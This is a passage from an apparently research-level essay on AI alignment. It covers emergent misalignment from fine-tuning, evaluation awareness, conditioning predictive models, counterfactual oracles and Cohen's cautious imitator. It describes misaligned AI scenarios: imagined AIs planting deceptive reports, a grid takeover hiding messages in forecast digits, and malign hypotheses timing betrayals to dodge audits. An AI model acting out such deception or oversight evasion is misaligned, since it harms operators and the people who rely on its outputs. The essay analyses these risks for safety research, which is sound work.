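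Costa and Vicente argue that a change of character explains only part of emergent misalignment. They asked the models to answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of each of 100 characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, although the models' scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, whether or not it also makes the assistant more villainous. If they are right, it would be misleading to describe the change only as a switch to the wrong speaker, because the model has partly lost the ability to represent a definite speaker.

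Researchers also disagree about how to interpret low rates of misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. By a common scoring rule, 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment that trained a model on deliberately harmful code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate can also depend on which model judges the answers and on the threshold used. Rates of a few per cent are therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a malicious character. The results for GPT-4.1 are harder to dismiss, because its score fell by more than 50 points after training on insecure code but did not fall after training on secure code.

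### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of training may not suppress misalignment in every context. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the insecure code data.

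Mixing harmful and harmless examples from the start had a similar result. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a message from someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Many of the fish recipes had nothing in common with the fishing trip conversation except fish.

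In another experiment, GPT-4o's training data was one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers on standard questions stayed below 0.4%, but rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for a format associated with code. Betley and colleagues had originally found no emergent misalignment in a comparison model trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues did find it in GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training when the test questions included similar cues.

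Of these experiments, the ones on hidden misalignment come closest to the problem of a hypothesis that passes every held-out test and fails later. Suppose Ana made some careless decisions at night, and the operator added many careful daytime decisions to the record. The model might learn to be reckless at night about everything, including equipment Ana always handled well, and tests on daytime questions would not reveal this.

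However, these models fail in response to cues from their training data, and no agent times the failures to affect the user. The operator could find the night-time fault by testing the model on night-time questions.

### Strange lessons from harmless data

The unintended speaker need not be hostile. In later experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a case from commercial development, in which a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after its release.

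A list of old bird names could come from a modern speaker who uses old names only for birds, or from a nineteenth-century speaker. The first hypothesis needs a special exception for birds. If the model already learned how people spoke in the nineteenth century during pretraining, the second hypothesis may be simpler, even though the people who assembled the list intended the first.

Only a few dozen such datasets were known, so Ye and colleagues automated the search for more. Their system looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would produce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. It tried the candidates on a small model, and stronger models then checked the results. The search produced 6,575 datasets, and many had the same effect on other kinds of models, including larger ones.

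Machine-learning researchers read 64 of these datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause. Guessing would have been right half the time, and a leading language model scored 86%. The system deliberately searched for surprising effects, so its success doesn't show how often ordinary data has them. But reading a record is an unreliable way to predict which explanation a model will adopt, so the operator would have to train the model and test it on a wide range of questions.

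Such a test would expose a nineteenth-century persona, which shows up whenever someone asks about the date or recent events, but it might not expose a malign hypothesis.

### Pretraining text about AI

When someone tells a language model that it is an AI assistant, its answers depend on what it predicts an AI assistant would do. Stories about dangerous AI could therefore make a model more dangerous. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a fairly small, 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first version received ordinary web text, and the second received web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, the researchers added invented documents about AI systems that behaved badly in difficult situations, and for the fourth, they added documents about AI systems that behaved well. The invented documents made up about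 1% of the training text.

The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. One set of scenarios was based on articles about AI safety, and the added documents described situations from this set. A second set, based on textbooks, tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
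|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the effect of good examples extended to the textbook questions. All four models then received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still made bad choices on only 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to remove in later training. Training on good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

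The experiment gives good evidence that pretraining can change a model's expectations about an AI character, but only limited evidence that stories about dangerous AI make the finished model worse. The researchers trained only one model for each condition and tested it with simple two-way choices.

Tice and colleagues call these expectations an "alignment prior", a much narrower idea than the universal prior. The experiment also shows that people can steer a model's predictions by writing text for it to learn from. But those people could add their documents directly to the training data. The agents in Christiano's argument would have to influence a predictor they cannot reach, so this result does not make their method more plausible.

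### Real situations and tests

Language models also contain information about whether somebody is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple detector designed to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use based on a model's internal activity. A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance, and the detector scored above 0.7 at the most informative layer in all six models studied. So, given one prompt of each kind, it would rate the test prompt as more test-like more than 70% of the time.

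A detector can find such information even if the model doesn't use it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes two ways a model might act on it. A model may behave well because it is being tested, and the paper cites earlier studies on this possibility. A model may also behave badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Test results could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

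The second possibility could affect even a model of Ana that had no goals. Suppose her record includes training drills on a simulated grid. She approves a certain risky change in 60% of drills, where nothing can break, but in only 1% of real storms. Half of the storm questions in the record come from drills. Wording typical of a drill appears in 80% of drills and 10% of real storms.

If the model applies these proportions after the operator installs it, it assigns an 89% probability that a question with that wording is a drill, and predicts a 53% chance that Ana would approve. But if only one storm question in a hundred is now a drill, the correct probabilities are about 7% for a drill and about 5% for approval. An operator who follows the more likely answer would make the dangerous change in a real storm because the model overestimated the probability of a drill.

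The predictor that believes in simulating agents makes a similar mistake about its surroundings, but for a different reason. Ana really did take part in drills, and nobody ran them to influence the model. The operator can prevent the model from confusing drills with real storms by labelling the drills in the record and stating truthfully, with each new question, whether the storm is real. Such labels would not help against simulating agents, who could copy them along with the rest of the record.

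## Asking what the person would do in situations that never occur

Ana's operator knows whether a storm is real or a drill, so she can label it truthfully. She doesn't have that knowledge about a situation that never happens, so the predictor has to infer what the rest of that imagined world is like. It may infer that advanced AI systems exist there and write under Ana's name. Hubinger and colleagues give the main plan for asking about such situations and the fullest account of what could go wrong.

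### Why the most useful questions are counterfactual

A model that predicts what Ana would say today saves her time. It would be far more valuable if it could predict what she would think about the continent's grid after fifty years of study, which she will never have time for, or what a team of engineers would write about it in 2060. Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI also depend on such answers.

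The main example in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is AI alignment research. A predictor could show its users the results of a long human research project before anyone has carried it out. Hubinger and colleagues hope this method can produce anything that a group of highly capable people could do in perhaps five years under perfect conditions. They do not expect it to give safe answers beyond human ability, because an accurate predictor would predict that such work came from an AI.

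The operator can ask about the future or about an altered present. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the language models of 2023 rarely predicted the future when given a future date, and instead produced present-day text with a later date on it. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. It was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. Training a model on documents in date order, or attaching a genuine date and web address to each, might teach it to treat future dates as real.

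Asking about the present avoids some of the strangeness of the future. But if the results of fifty years of study appeared tomorrow, they would need an unusual explanation, as would the flawless grid redesign described earlier.

### How the predictor imagines the rest of the world

The operator can only give the model text that would exist if Ana had studied for fifty years, such as the title page of a report with Ana's name and the date 2076. She cannot directly make those fifty years a fact inside the model. The model infers which worlds would most likely produce that page, then predicts what follows it. Hubinger and colleagues call this an *observation conditional*. The model can also infer earlier events from later ones, just as we would infer that treasure was probably in the ground yesterday if we learned that somebody will dig it up in Toronto tomorrow.

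Ana might have written the report, but so might a novelist, someone playing an April Fools' joke, or an AI that signed it with her name. The page might also be a prompt somebody invented to get an answer from a language model. The operator can make some of these less likely by adding details such as reviews by other engineers, copies of the page from several dates, or cryptographically signed endorsements.

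Small details in a prompt can greatly change what a model writes. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When the heading also described the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The second output looked more like a serious attempt, but it did not show whether the model was trying to solve the problem or only predicting a document presented as a solution.

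Some conditions contradict what the model has already learned. The probability of an answer A under a condition B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B),

which is undefined if the model gives B a probability of zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that any answer could then appear valid. A real network would still produce some answer, but the rules of probability would not determine what it should be.

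The imagined person may also notice that something is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues consider a company that makes its decisions by asking a model to continue an interview with Bill Gates. The imagined Gates might realise from the questions that somebody was using his answers to run a company, and conclude that he was in a simulation. It is not clear how he would react. Ana might likewise become suspicious if her fifty years of study contained events that made sense only as somebody's prompt.

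### Why the likeliest author may be an AI

Suppose the operator asks for an outstanding report on grid design from 2060. In 70% of the futures the predictor imagines, AI systems write the research, and in the other 30% people do. An AI-written report fits the request with a probability of 0.2, and a human one with a probability of 0.02, because few human reports are that good. The probability that an AI wrote the requested report is then

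(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.02) = 0.14 ÷ 0.146 ≈ 96%.

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is ordinary. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to asking who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the answer was probably a pair of brilliant people, and by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. The same calculation in terms of odds is

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.2 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 23 to 1 in favour of an AI author.

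The first factor measures how common AI authors are, and the second measures how much better their work fits the request. Both grow as AI systems improve.

An AI author is not necessarily hostile. If one AI author in ten is misaligned and its reports fit the request equally well, about 9.6% of the answers come from a misaligned AI. Hubinger and colleagues assume for planning purposes that reading such an answer is always fatal. This is very cautious, since the predictor can only guess what a far more intelligent AI would write, but they argue that a poor imitation could still do harm. Nobody should trust a human researcher who was trying as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write, even though the researcher has only human intelligence.

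This danger could make the plan pointless. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in 2060, predictions of that year's research are probably safe, but humanity was probably going to be safe anyway. If misaligned AIs are likely, the predictions are dangerous when people most need help. The plan reduces the overall risk only if the operator can find conditions under which the predicted authors are safer than those in the real future would be.

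Hubinger and colleagues found one hint that language models already make inferences about AI authors. GPT-3.5 completed an article on the future of AI and added that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, it gave the name Sophia. But developers had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention AI, and the same prompt later produced different text. A single sample like this is very weak evidence about what the model had inferred.

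### How an imagined AI could attack the reader

An AI in an imagined 2060 might know from historical records that people in the 2020s used predictors to read texts from its time. It could publish a report under Ana's name that would mislead those people if a predictor showed it to them, for example by recommending control software with a hidden fault. The attack happens entirely in the predictor's picture of 2060, but the real operator reads the report.

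This attack is easier than the one in Christiano's argument about the universal prior, because the imagined AI exists in a version of our own future, may have descriptions of the predictor, and can influence it through an ordinary publication. The attack also doesn't require the predictor to use the universal prior, only to assign a non-negligible probability to such an AI, which might be accurate.

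The motive is less obvious, because the report cannot change the imagined AI's own past, and deceiving people in another world does not directly benefit the AI in its own. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many misaligned AIs would not care to do this, but think the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor's output reflects this. If one in a hundred of the misaligned authors in the example wrote for the predictor's readers, about one answer in a thousand would be such an attack. The other misaligned authors might still be dangerous, since a report meant to deceive people in 2060 could also deceive the operator.

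Imagined AIs could also run many copies of the predictor, like the distant superintelligences described earlier, except that these AIs belong to a possible future of our own world. The predictor might then forecast that the AIs simulating it were about to change something. Hubinger and colleagues call this *anthropic capture*.

Whether anthropic capture works depends on whether the predictor treats the source of its data as known. If it has learned to predict one physical source, such as the text stored by the logging software in Ana's control room, then a simulated control room is irrelevant because it is a different source, even if somebody runs a million simulations. A predictor that treats the source as unknown, as the universal prior does, has to consider simulated sources as well.

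A model can perform well in training without the idea of a simulation, so it might never form that idea. However, a model that learned to search very generally for explanations of its data would also find the explanation that the data comes from a simulation. The operator cannot exclude this explanation by adding conditions, because simulators can reproduce any condition she adds. Asking about the past does not help either. Hubinger and colleagues think people would probably have to examine the model's internal workings to be confident that it had learned to predict the physical source.

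### Conditions that exclude advanced AI

The most direct remedy is to ask about a world where AI progress has stopped. The condition might describe a disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war after which some researchers keep working. If such a condition reduced the share of futures with AI-written research from 70% to 1%, the probability of an AI author in the example would fall from 96% to about 9%.

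But the operator can supply only reports of the disaster, and an AI that already existed in secret could fake them. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI existing, and predicts that it would produce whatever evidence the operator asks about. Stricter conditions then raise the probability the predictor assigns to a hidden AI, as in this invented example.

| Condition | Chance of meeting it without a hidden AI | Chance that a hidden AI wrote the answer |
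|---|---|---|
| Chip production stops | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Chip production stops, and Ana's team makes a major discovery | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Chip production stops, and the team completes a flawless redesign | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The probability of a hidden AI limits how unlikely a condition the operator can safely use. Both probabilities are the ones the predictor assigns, which may differ from the operator's. She might think a nuclear war is fairly likely, while the predictor has learned enough about international politics to assign it a probability near zero.

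Training only on older text would lower the limit, since a secret superintelligence was less plausible in the past. But the model would lack recent knowledge, and the operator could ask only about times up to the present. If she trained the model on data up to 2022 and then described a nuclear war in 2020, the description would contradict the training data, and the model might treat it as fiction or as evidence of deception.

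Another proposal is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns its source never contains any. Developers would have to filter the data almost perfectly, because a single AI-written document would contradict the rule. An AI the model imagines could also persuade people to write what it wanted.

The operator could instead accept AI authors and describe a world in which they are more likely to be safe, perhaps because every major company uses a reliable method of alignment. But she would need to know which method was reliable, and then she could use it herself. Hubinger and colleagues think describing such a world could still serve as a backup in case the attempt to exclude AI fails.

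### Smaller steps and narrower questions

Asking for less reduces AI authors' advantage. Instead of an outstanding report from 2060, the operator might ask what Ana would write after one more month of study. If human and AI reports fit this request equally well, the second factor in the odds falls from 10 to 1. The probability of an AI author is still 70% if AI systems write research in 70% of the imagined worlds, but it is 1% if a condition has already reduced that share to 1%. Asking for less is therefore most useful when combined with conditions that exclude AI.

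Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a list of increasingly ambitious requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Asking for work beyond the model's ability makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, without improving the answer. However, this method can produce what Ana would conclude after fifty years of work only if the model can predict that much work and the request still leads it to predict a human author.

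The operator could also divide the fifty years into fifty questions of one year each. A year of research that appears overnight is much less likely than research that takes a year, so each earlier answer she included in a later question would raise the probability the model assigns to unusual explanations. The questions therefore have to be independent, which excludes most work where each step builds on the last.

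Asking many questions also creates more chances for an attack. If each question has an independent 1% chance of producing a misaligned AI's answer, the chance of at least one such answer in fifty is about 39%. The risk grows less if the same fact determines whether every answer is safe. Suppose the model assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to misaligned AIs existing in these worlds, and the operator doesn't know which. The answers would then be all safe or all dangerous, and asking more questions would not change the probability of danger.

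Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the model how people should question it. Humans could more plausibly solve this problem than all of alignment, so the model is more likely to predict an answer written by a human. The operator would still need some reason to trust that first answer. The imagined researchers might also report finding no safe method, and developers who had relied on finding one could lose their lead over less careful competitors.

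### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

Even an honest forecast can cause harm by influencing what happens. If a widely trusted model predicts that a company's shares will fall, investors may sell, causing the fall. A system that chooses its answers to maximize accuracy has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. It may also favor outcomes that are easy to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues note that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

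Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that removes this incentive. An *oracle* is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random event decides whether people will see it. Usually they do, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.
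3. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let E be the event that the system hides the answer, o the oracle's answer, and F the quantity it forecasts. The reward is

R = −(F − o)² if E happens, and 0 otherwise.

When E happens, the expected squared error is the variance of F plus the squared difference between the oracle's answer o and the average value of F. The oracle cannot change the variance or the average, because nobody reads its answer. It therefore minimizes this error by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F when its answer stays hidden.

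Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but only because people saw it.

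The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, so it learned to answer 6 in this case. Its error on public forecasts stayed above zero because those forecasts changed the profits. This shows that the scoring rule works as predicted mathematically, but such a simple network could not have found a manipulative answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the design as two worlds, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the other. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only in the system's planning model. The operator then never has to discard a real answer, but also has no real hidden answers to check the model against.

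The original design gets feedback because the situation it asks about sometimes occurs, but this also limits what the operator can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the question "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if people test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. To ask what Ana would conclude after fifty years of study, the operator would have to let her study for fifty years each time.

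Oracles can undermine one another. If the system hides one oracle's answer and the operator asks a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's forecast should account for her reading the second answer and acting on it. The forecast then describes a world still influenced by a prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody may repeat a question whose answer was hidden.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses several predictors to solve a related problem. When a person asks what would happen under each of several actions, a predictor optimized for a high score may steer her towards the action whose results are easiest to forecast. Hudson proves that zero-sum competition between predictors removes this incentive, because an action that is easier to forecast helps every competitor and so gives none of them an advantage. In experiments in a simple simulated environment,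 this kind of training could also eliminate manipulation that predictors had already learned.

### Why unread answers do not remove simulating agents

With a counterfactual oracle, the predictor forecasts a different situation but uses the same hypotheses. The hidden answers work much like the random audits described earlier, so if they are rare, they will probably miss a single decisive betrayal.

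The world in which nobody reads the oracle's answer may also contain a misaligned AI. If the operator asks what report Ana's team will publish in 2060, the oracle has to predict what the report's author would write in that world. The author could be a misaligned AI that writes the report to deceive people in worlds where the answer is read.

Critics of the design have described how such an AI could exploit the reward itself. Suppose the oracle forecasts next month's peak demand for electricity, and a misaligned AI takes over the grid during the month. In the world where nobody saw the forecast, the AI could make demand match it exactly, giving the oracle a perfect score. In return, the forecast's last digits would have to contain a message that leads people in the world where it is read to build a similar AI sooner. If several oracles made forecasts that overlapped in time, each one could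 bring the takeover forward again.

This scheme requires an oracle that will do anything to raise its score, and an AI that will work in one world to gain an advantage in another. It also requires an AI that would have arisen anyway, although two oracles might cooperate to create one. Forecasting only a few minutes ahead would leave much less time for a takeover.

Hubinger and colleagues adapt the idea to language models by describing a world where people have promised to ignore the model's output whenever a physical random-number generator gives a certain result. The operator then asks the model what happens after that result. But she can describe only a report of the result, which a hidden AI could forge. If the result has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden AI exists and would always forge the report, then conditioning on the report raises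 the probability of a hidden AI to about 9%.

Any other predictors in the imagined world could forecast this model's answer, and people might act on those forecasts even though they had ignored the answer itself. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the condition probably has to exclude all powerful AI systems, which brings back the difficulties of describing such a world.

### The debate since 2023

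The plan attracted little follow-up work. A year later, *The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024) reported that reactions had been mostly positive but that most of the authors had moved on to other subjects. Hudson still thought the approach worth pursuing, partly because any AI that chooses actions for their consequences must have some way to predict those consequences. Hudson acknowledged that a model able to predict the real world may need extra training to handle hypothetical ones, but pointed out that people could use predictors without asking about hypothetical worlds.

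One commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models* still thought that models predicting a deceptive AI's output would be a huge and important problem for future systems. Another doubted that the plan could work, because it requires a model to treat a prompt as evidence about a world and people to understand which world the prompt describes. If people try different prompts until the answers look good, they lose the understanding that was supposed to make the method safer than ordinary training by reward. This critic also expected careful conditioning to get less useful work out of a model than other training methods do, so people might have to wait for a larger and more dangerous model to get the same work done. Hudson replied that larger models were likely to arrive anyway, so researchers should prepare for the problems they would bring.

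*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training data distinguishes "someone claimed x" from "x is true". The operator could then ask how likely a grid design is to cause a blackout, instead of what a report signed by Ana would say about it. The predictor would treat a deceptive report as evidence about its author and would not have to imitate it. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

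This addresses the problem of who wrote the text, at least for questions of fact. It does not replace Ana's judgement about which risks are worth taking. The method for labelling the data is also still a list of requirements, not a completed algorithm. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, assuming, among other things, that such predictors are rare before training. They judge answers against the posterior given the data, which they accept can be wrong if the prior is bad. The proof would therefore not protect the operator from a malign prior, since a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would give malign hypotheses the same weight as the posterior does.

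## Limiting what is done with the predictions

The operator can also guard against malign hypotheses by changing how the system turns forecasts into actions. The system can give each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, rather than the average, and use the remaining probability to ask Ana. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that works this way and proved that it asks less and less often. Their proof requires the true hypothesis to be among the plausible ones, and Ana may have to answer an enormous number of questions if many malign hypotheses have as much weight as the true one.

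### Acting only where plausible hypotheses agree

For each question, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. Only answers that Ana gave herself count as evidence, so the model can't grow more confident by watching its own actions.
2. It keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The operator chooses α, which is a small number.
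3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
5. If the hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one. The model asks Ana with the leftover probability, follows her answer and updates the weights.

In the earlier example, the true hypothesis has one-ninth of the weight and gives a 1% probability that Ana approves a dangerous change. The malign hypothesis has eight-ninths and gives 99%. Suppose α is 0.001, so the model keeps both. The lowest probability of approval is 0.01, from the true hypothesis. The lowest probability of refusal is also 0.01, from the malign one. The probability that the model asks Ana is therefore

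1 − (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.98.

Ana approves such a change 1% of the time, so the total probability of approval is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2%. A predictor that averaged the two hypotheses would put the probability of approval at 88%.

On routine questions, both hypotheses assign a probability of 99% to Ana's usual answer and 1% to the other. The lowest probabilities for the two answers then add up to one, so none of these questions go to Ana. Random audits would mostly send her routine questions, whereas this method sends her the ones on which a malign hypothesis differs from the true one.

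Each refusal divides the odds in favour of the malign hypothesis by 99, so it soon drops out.

| Refusals so far | Weight of the malign hypothesis | Chance that the model asks Ana | Total chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0% | 1% |

After the second refusal, the malign hypothesis falls below the threshold, and the model refuses such changes as reliably as Ana does.

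The result depends on α. If the operator had set it to 0.2, the true hypothesis would have been excluded from the start because its weight was too low. The malign hypothesis would have had no competitor, and the model would have approved the change 99% of the time without asking anyone.

The method depends on a person who can answer, so the model cannot give a prediction when the question is about a situation that will never occur. The method also does not stop a counterfactual attack in which a hostile AI deceives the imagined Ana. Every hypothesis, including the true one, might correctly predict that the deceived Ana would approve, so there would be no disagreement to detect. The operator would still have to choose safer questions.

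### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the weight of the true hypothesis at the start. Cohen and colleagues assume that w is above zero, meaning that the model can represent the real Ana exactly. Under this assumption,

probability that the model always keeps the true hypothesis ≥ 1 − α/w.

In the example, w is 1/9 and α is 0.001, so the probability is at least 99.1%. The true hypothesis can drop out only if its weight falls below 0.001, meaning the inverse of its weight rises from 9 to more than 1,000. As Cohen pointed out in a later discussion, this inverse does not rise on average as Ana's answers arrive. Because it is also positive, its probability of growing from 9 to 1,000 is at most 9 in 1,000. The true hypothesis could drop out if Ana mistakenly approved two dangerous changes in a row.

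Another theorem limits how often the model asks. If q_t is the probability that it asks on question t, and there are n possible actions,

expected value of Σ q_t³ ≤ n × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

The theorem keeps the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities finite however many questions arrive, so the model must query Ana less and less often. But the total number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, if q_t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but Ana would answer about 2,000 of the first million questions and about 6,300 of the first ten million.

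The limit is also extremely loose. With the numbers in the example, it is about 4.6 × 10^11, although two answers are enough to remove the malign hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. If α shrinks in proportion to w, dividing the true hypothesis's weight by ten makes the limit about 10,000 times larger. They call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

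Their simulation shows how far practice can differ from the bound. They imagined an employee of a travel agency who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. For each request, she decides at random, with probabilities suited to that client, whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. The imitator considered 531,441 hypotheses about her probabilities. A client left if the recommendations clearly came from the wrong probabilities.

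The simulation ran for 32,768 time steps, with a request in about 12,300 of them. The imitator asked the employee about 487 times on average, and no client left in 20 runs. With equal starting weights, the theorem's limit for this case would be about 2 × 10^50. However, none of the hypotheses in the simulation were malign, and the true one was certain to be among them.

The theorem most relevant to safety concerns events that would be very unlikely if Ana made every decision herself. As long as the model keeps the true hypothesis, its own probability for an action is never higher than Ana's. Adding the cases in which it asks her gives

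total probability of an action ≤ (1 + q_t) × Ana's probability of it.

One decision can therefore at most double the probability of a dangerous act. Cohen and colleagues use this to limit the probability of a bad event over many decisions, but the limit holds only if the grid and Ana respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. This condition would fail if Ana became careless because she expected the model to catch her mistakes.

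The resulting bound falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under Ana. Even for a single decision, the bound in the example stays above one, and so rules nothing out, unless the event's probability under Ana is below about 10^(−3,300). The theorem shows that a cautious imitator can preserve safety in principle, but it does not give the operator a usable safety margin, and the inequality for a single decision is far more useful.

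### How many questions would Ana have to answer?

Cohen announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is the danger that training selects a model with goals of its own. Christiano replied with a case where it seems impossible to reduce the number of questions.

Suppose there are a million equally weighted hypotheses about Ana, only one of them true, and a million decisions. On each of 999,999 decisions, a single false hypothesis gives a different answer from all the others. On the remaining decision, every false hypothesis gives the same catastrophic answer and only the true one differs. The operator can't tell which decision this is, because every decision shows the same split of one hypothesis against 999,999. The outlier might always be the true hypothesis, so the operator has to ask Ana about all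 million decisions.

The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano guessed that the true hypothesis about a human has a prior below 2^(−10^14), which would make the number absurdly large. Cohen agreed with the reasoning but thought the case was unrealistic at the start of learning. Most false hypotheses would be wrong about almost everything, so each early answer would eliminate a large share of them. The remaining hypotheses would all be able to predict Ana well, and the weight of the true one would depend mainly on how it compares with the malign ones.

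Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, sketched a rule that makes this comparison explicit. She assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, that malign hypotheses together have at most ε, and that Ana never makes a mistake. For each yes-or-no question, the system adds up the weights on each side, counting only hypotheses that match all of Ana's answers so far. If one side leads by more than ε, the system gives that side's answer, because malign hypotheses cannot have decided the result. It also answers if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it asks Ana.

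At first, each of Ana's answers to a close question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The total number of questions is therefore roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a billion, the first term is about 10 and the second is a million. Ana would have to answer as many questions as she did for the original record, which took her more than eight years. Christiano accepted the calculation for a person who never slips, but for a person who sometimes does, he expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², or a trillion in this example.

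A threshold low enough to keep the true hypothesis leads to a million questions when the malign weight is divided among a million hypotheses that betray the user at different moments. If a single malign hypothesis had a million times the weight of the true one, α would still have to be below about one in a million, but even with α at one in a billion, eight refusals would be enough to remove the malign hypothesis.

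### Would there be so many malign hypotheses?

Christiano thought ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more. He argued that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising for the intended model to be 100 bits longer than a malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. If one malign model is 100 bits shorter, there should be about 2^100 malign models shorter than the intended one, because adding useless bits to a program produces many variants of it.

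Cohen's best guess was that the malign model is longer than a model that only predicts Ana, because it has to predict her and also decide when to deceive. Christiano objected that a part of a program can be longer than the program when written out separately, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He added that if Cohen's argument worked, nobody would need the cautious imitator, because the operator could just use the simplest model. Cohen agreed. He thought his argument was more likely right than wrong, but he was working on the algorithm in case it was wrong.

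In their later defence of imitation, Cohen and Hutter note that most arguments against it involve a subroutine inside the imitator that takes control of its output. The cautious imitator is a safeguard for anyone not fully convinced by their rebuttals.

The number of questions also depends on when the malign hypotheses betray the user. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same important moments, so that one answer from Ana would expose them all. If they spread their betrayals out, Ana would run out of patience with the questions, but the agents in a hypothesis she had already exposed would gain nothing from that. Christiano replied that competent agents would avoid any moment when a question was almost certain. If there were two billion malign hypotheses and the operator allowed a billion questions, some of the two billion best opportunities would have at most a 50% chance of a question.

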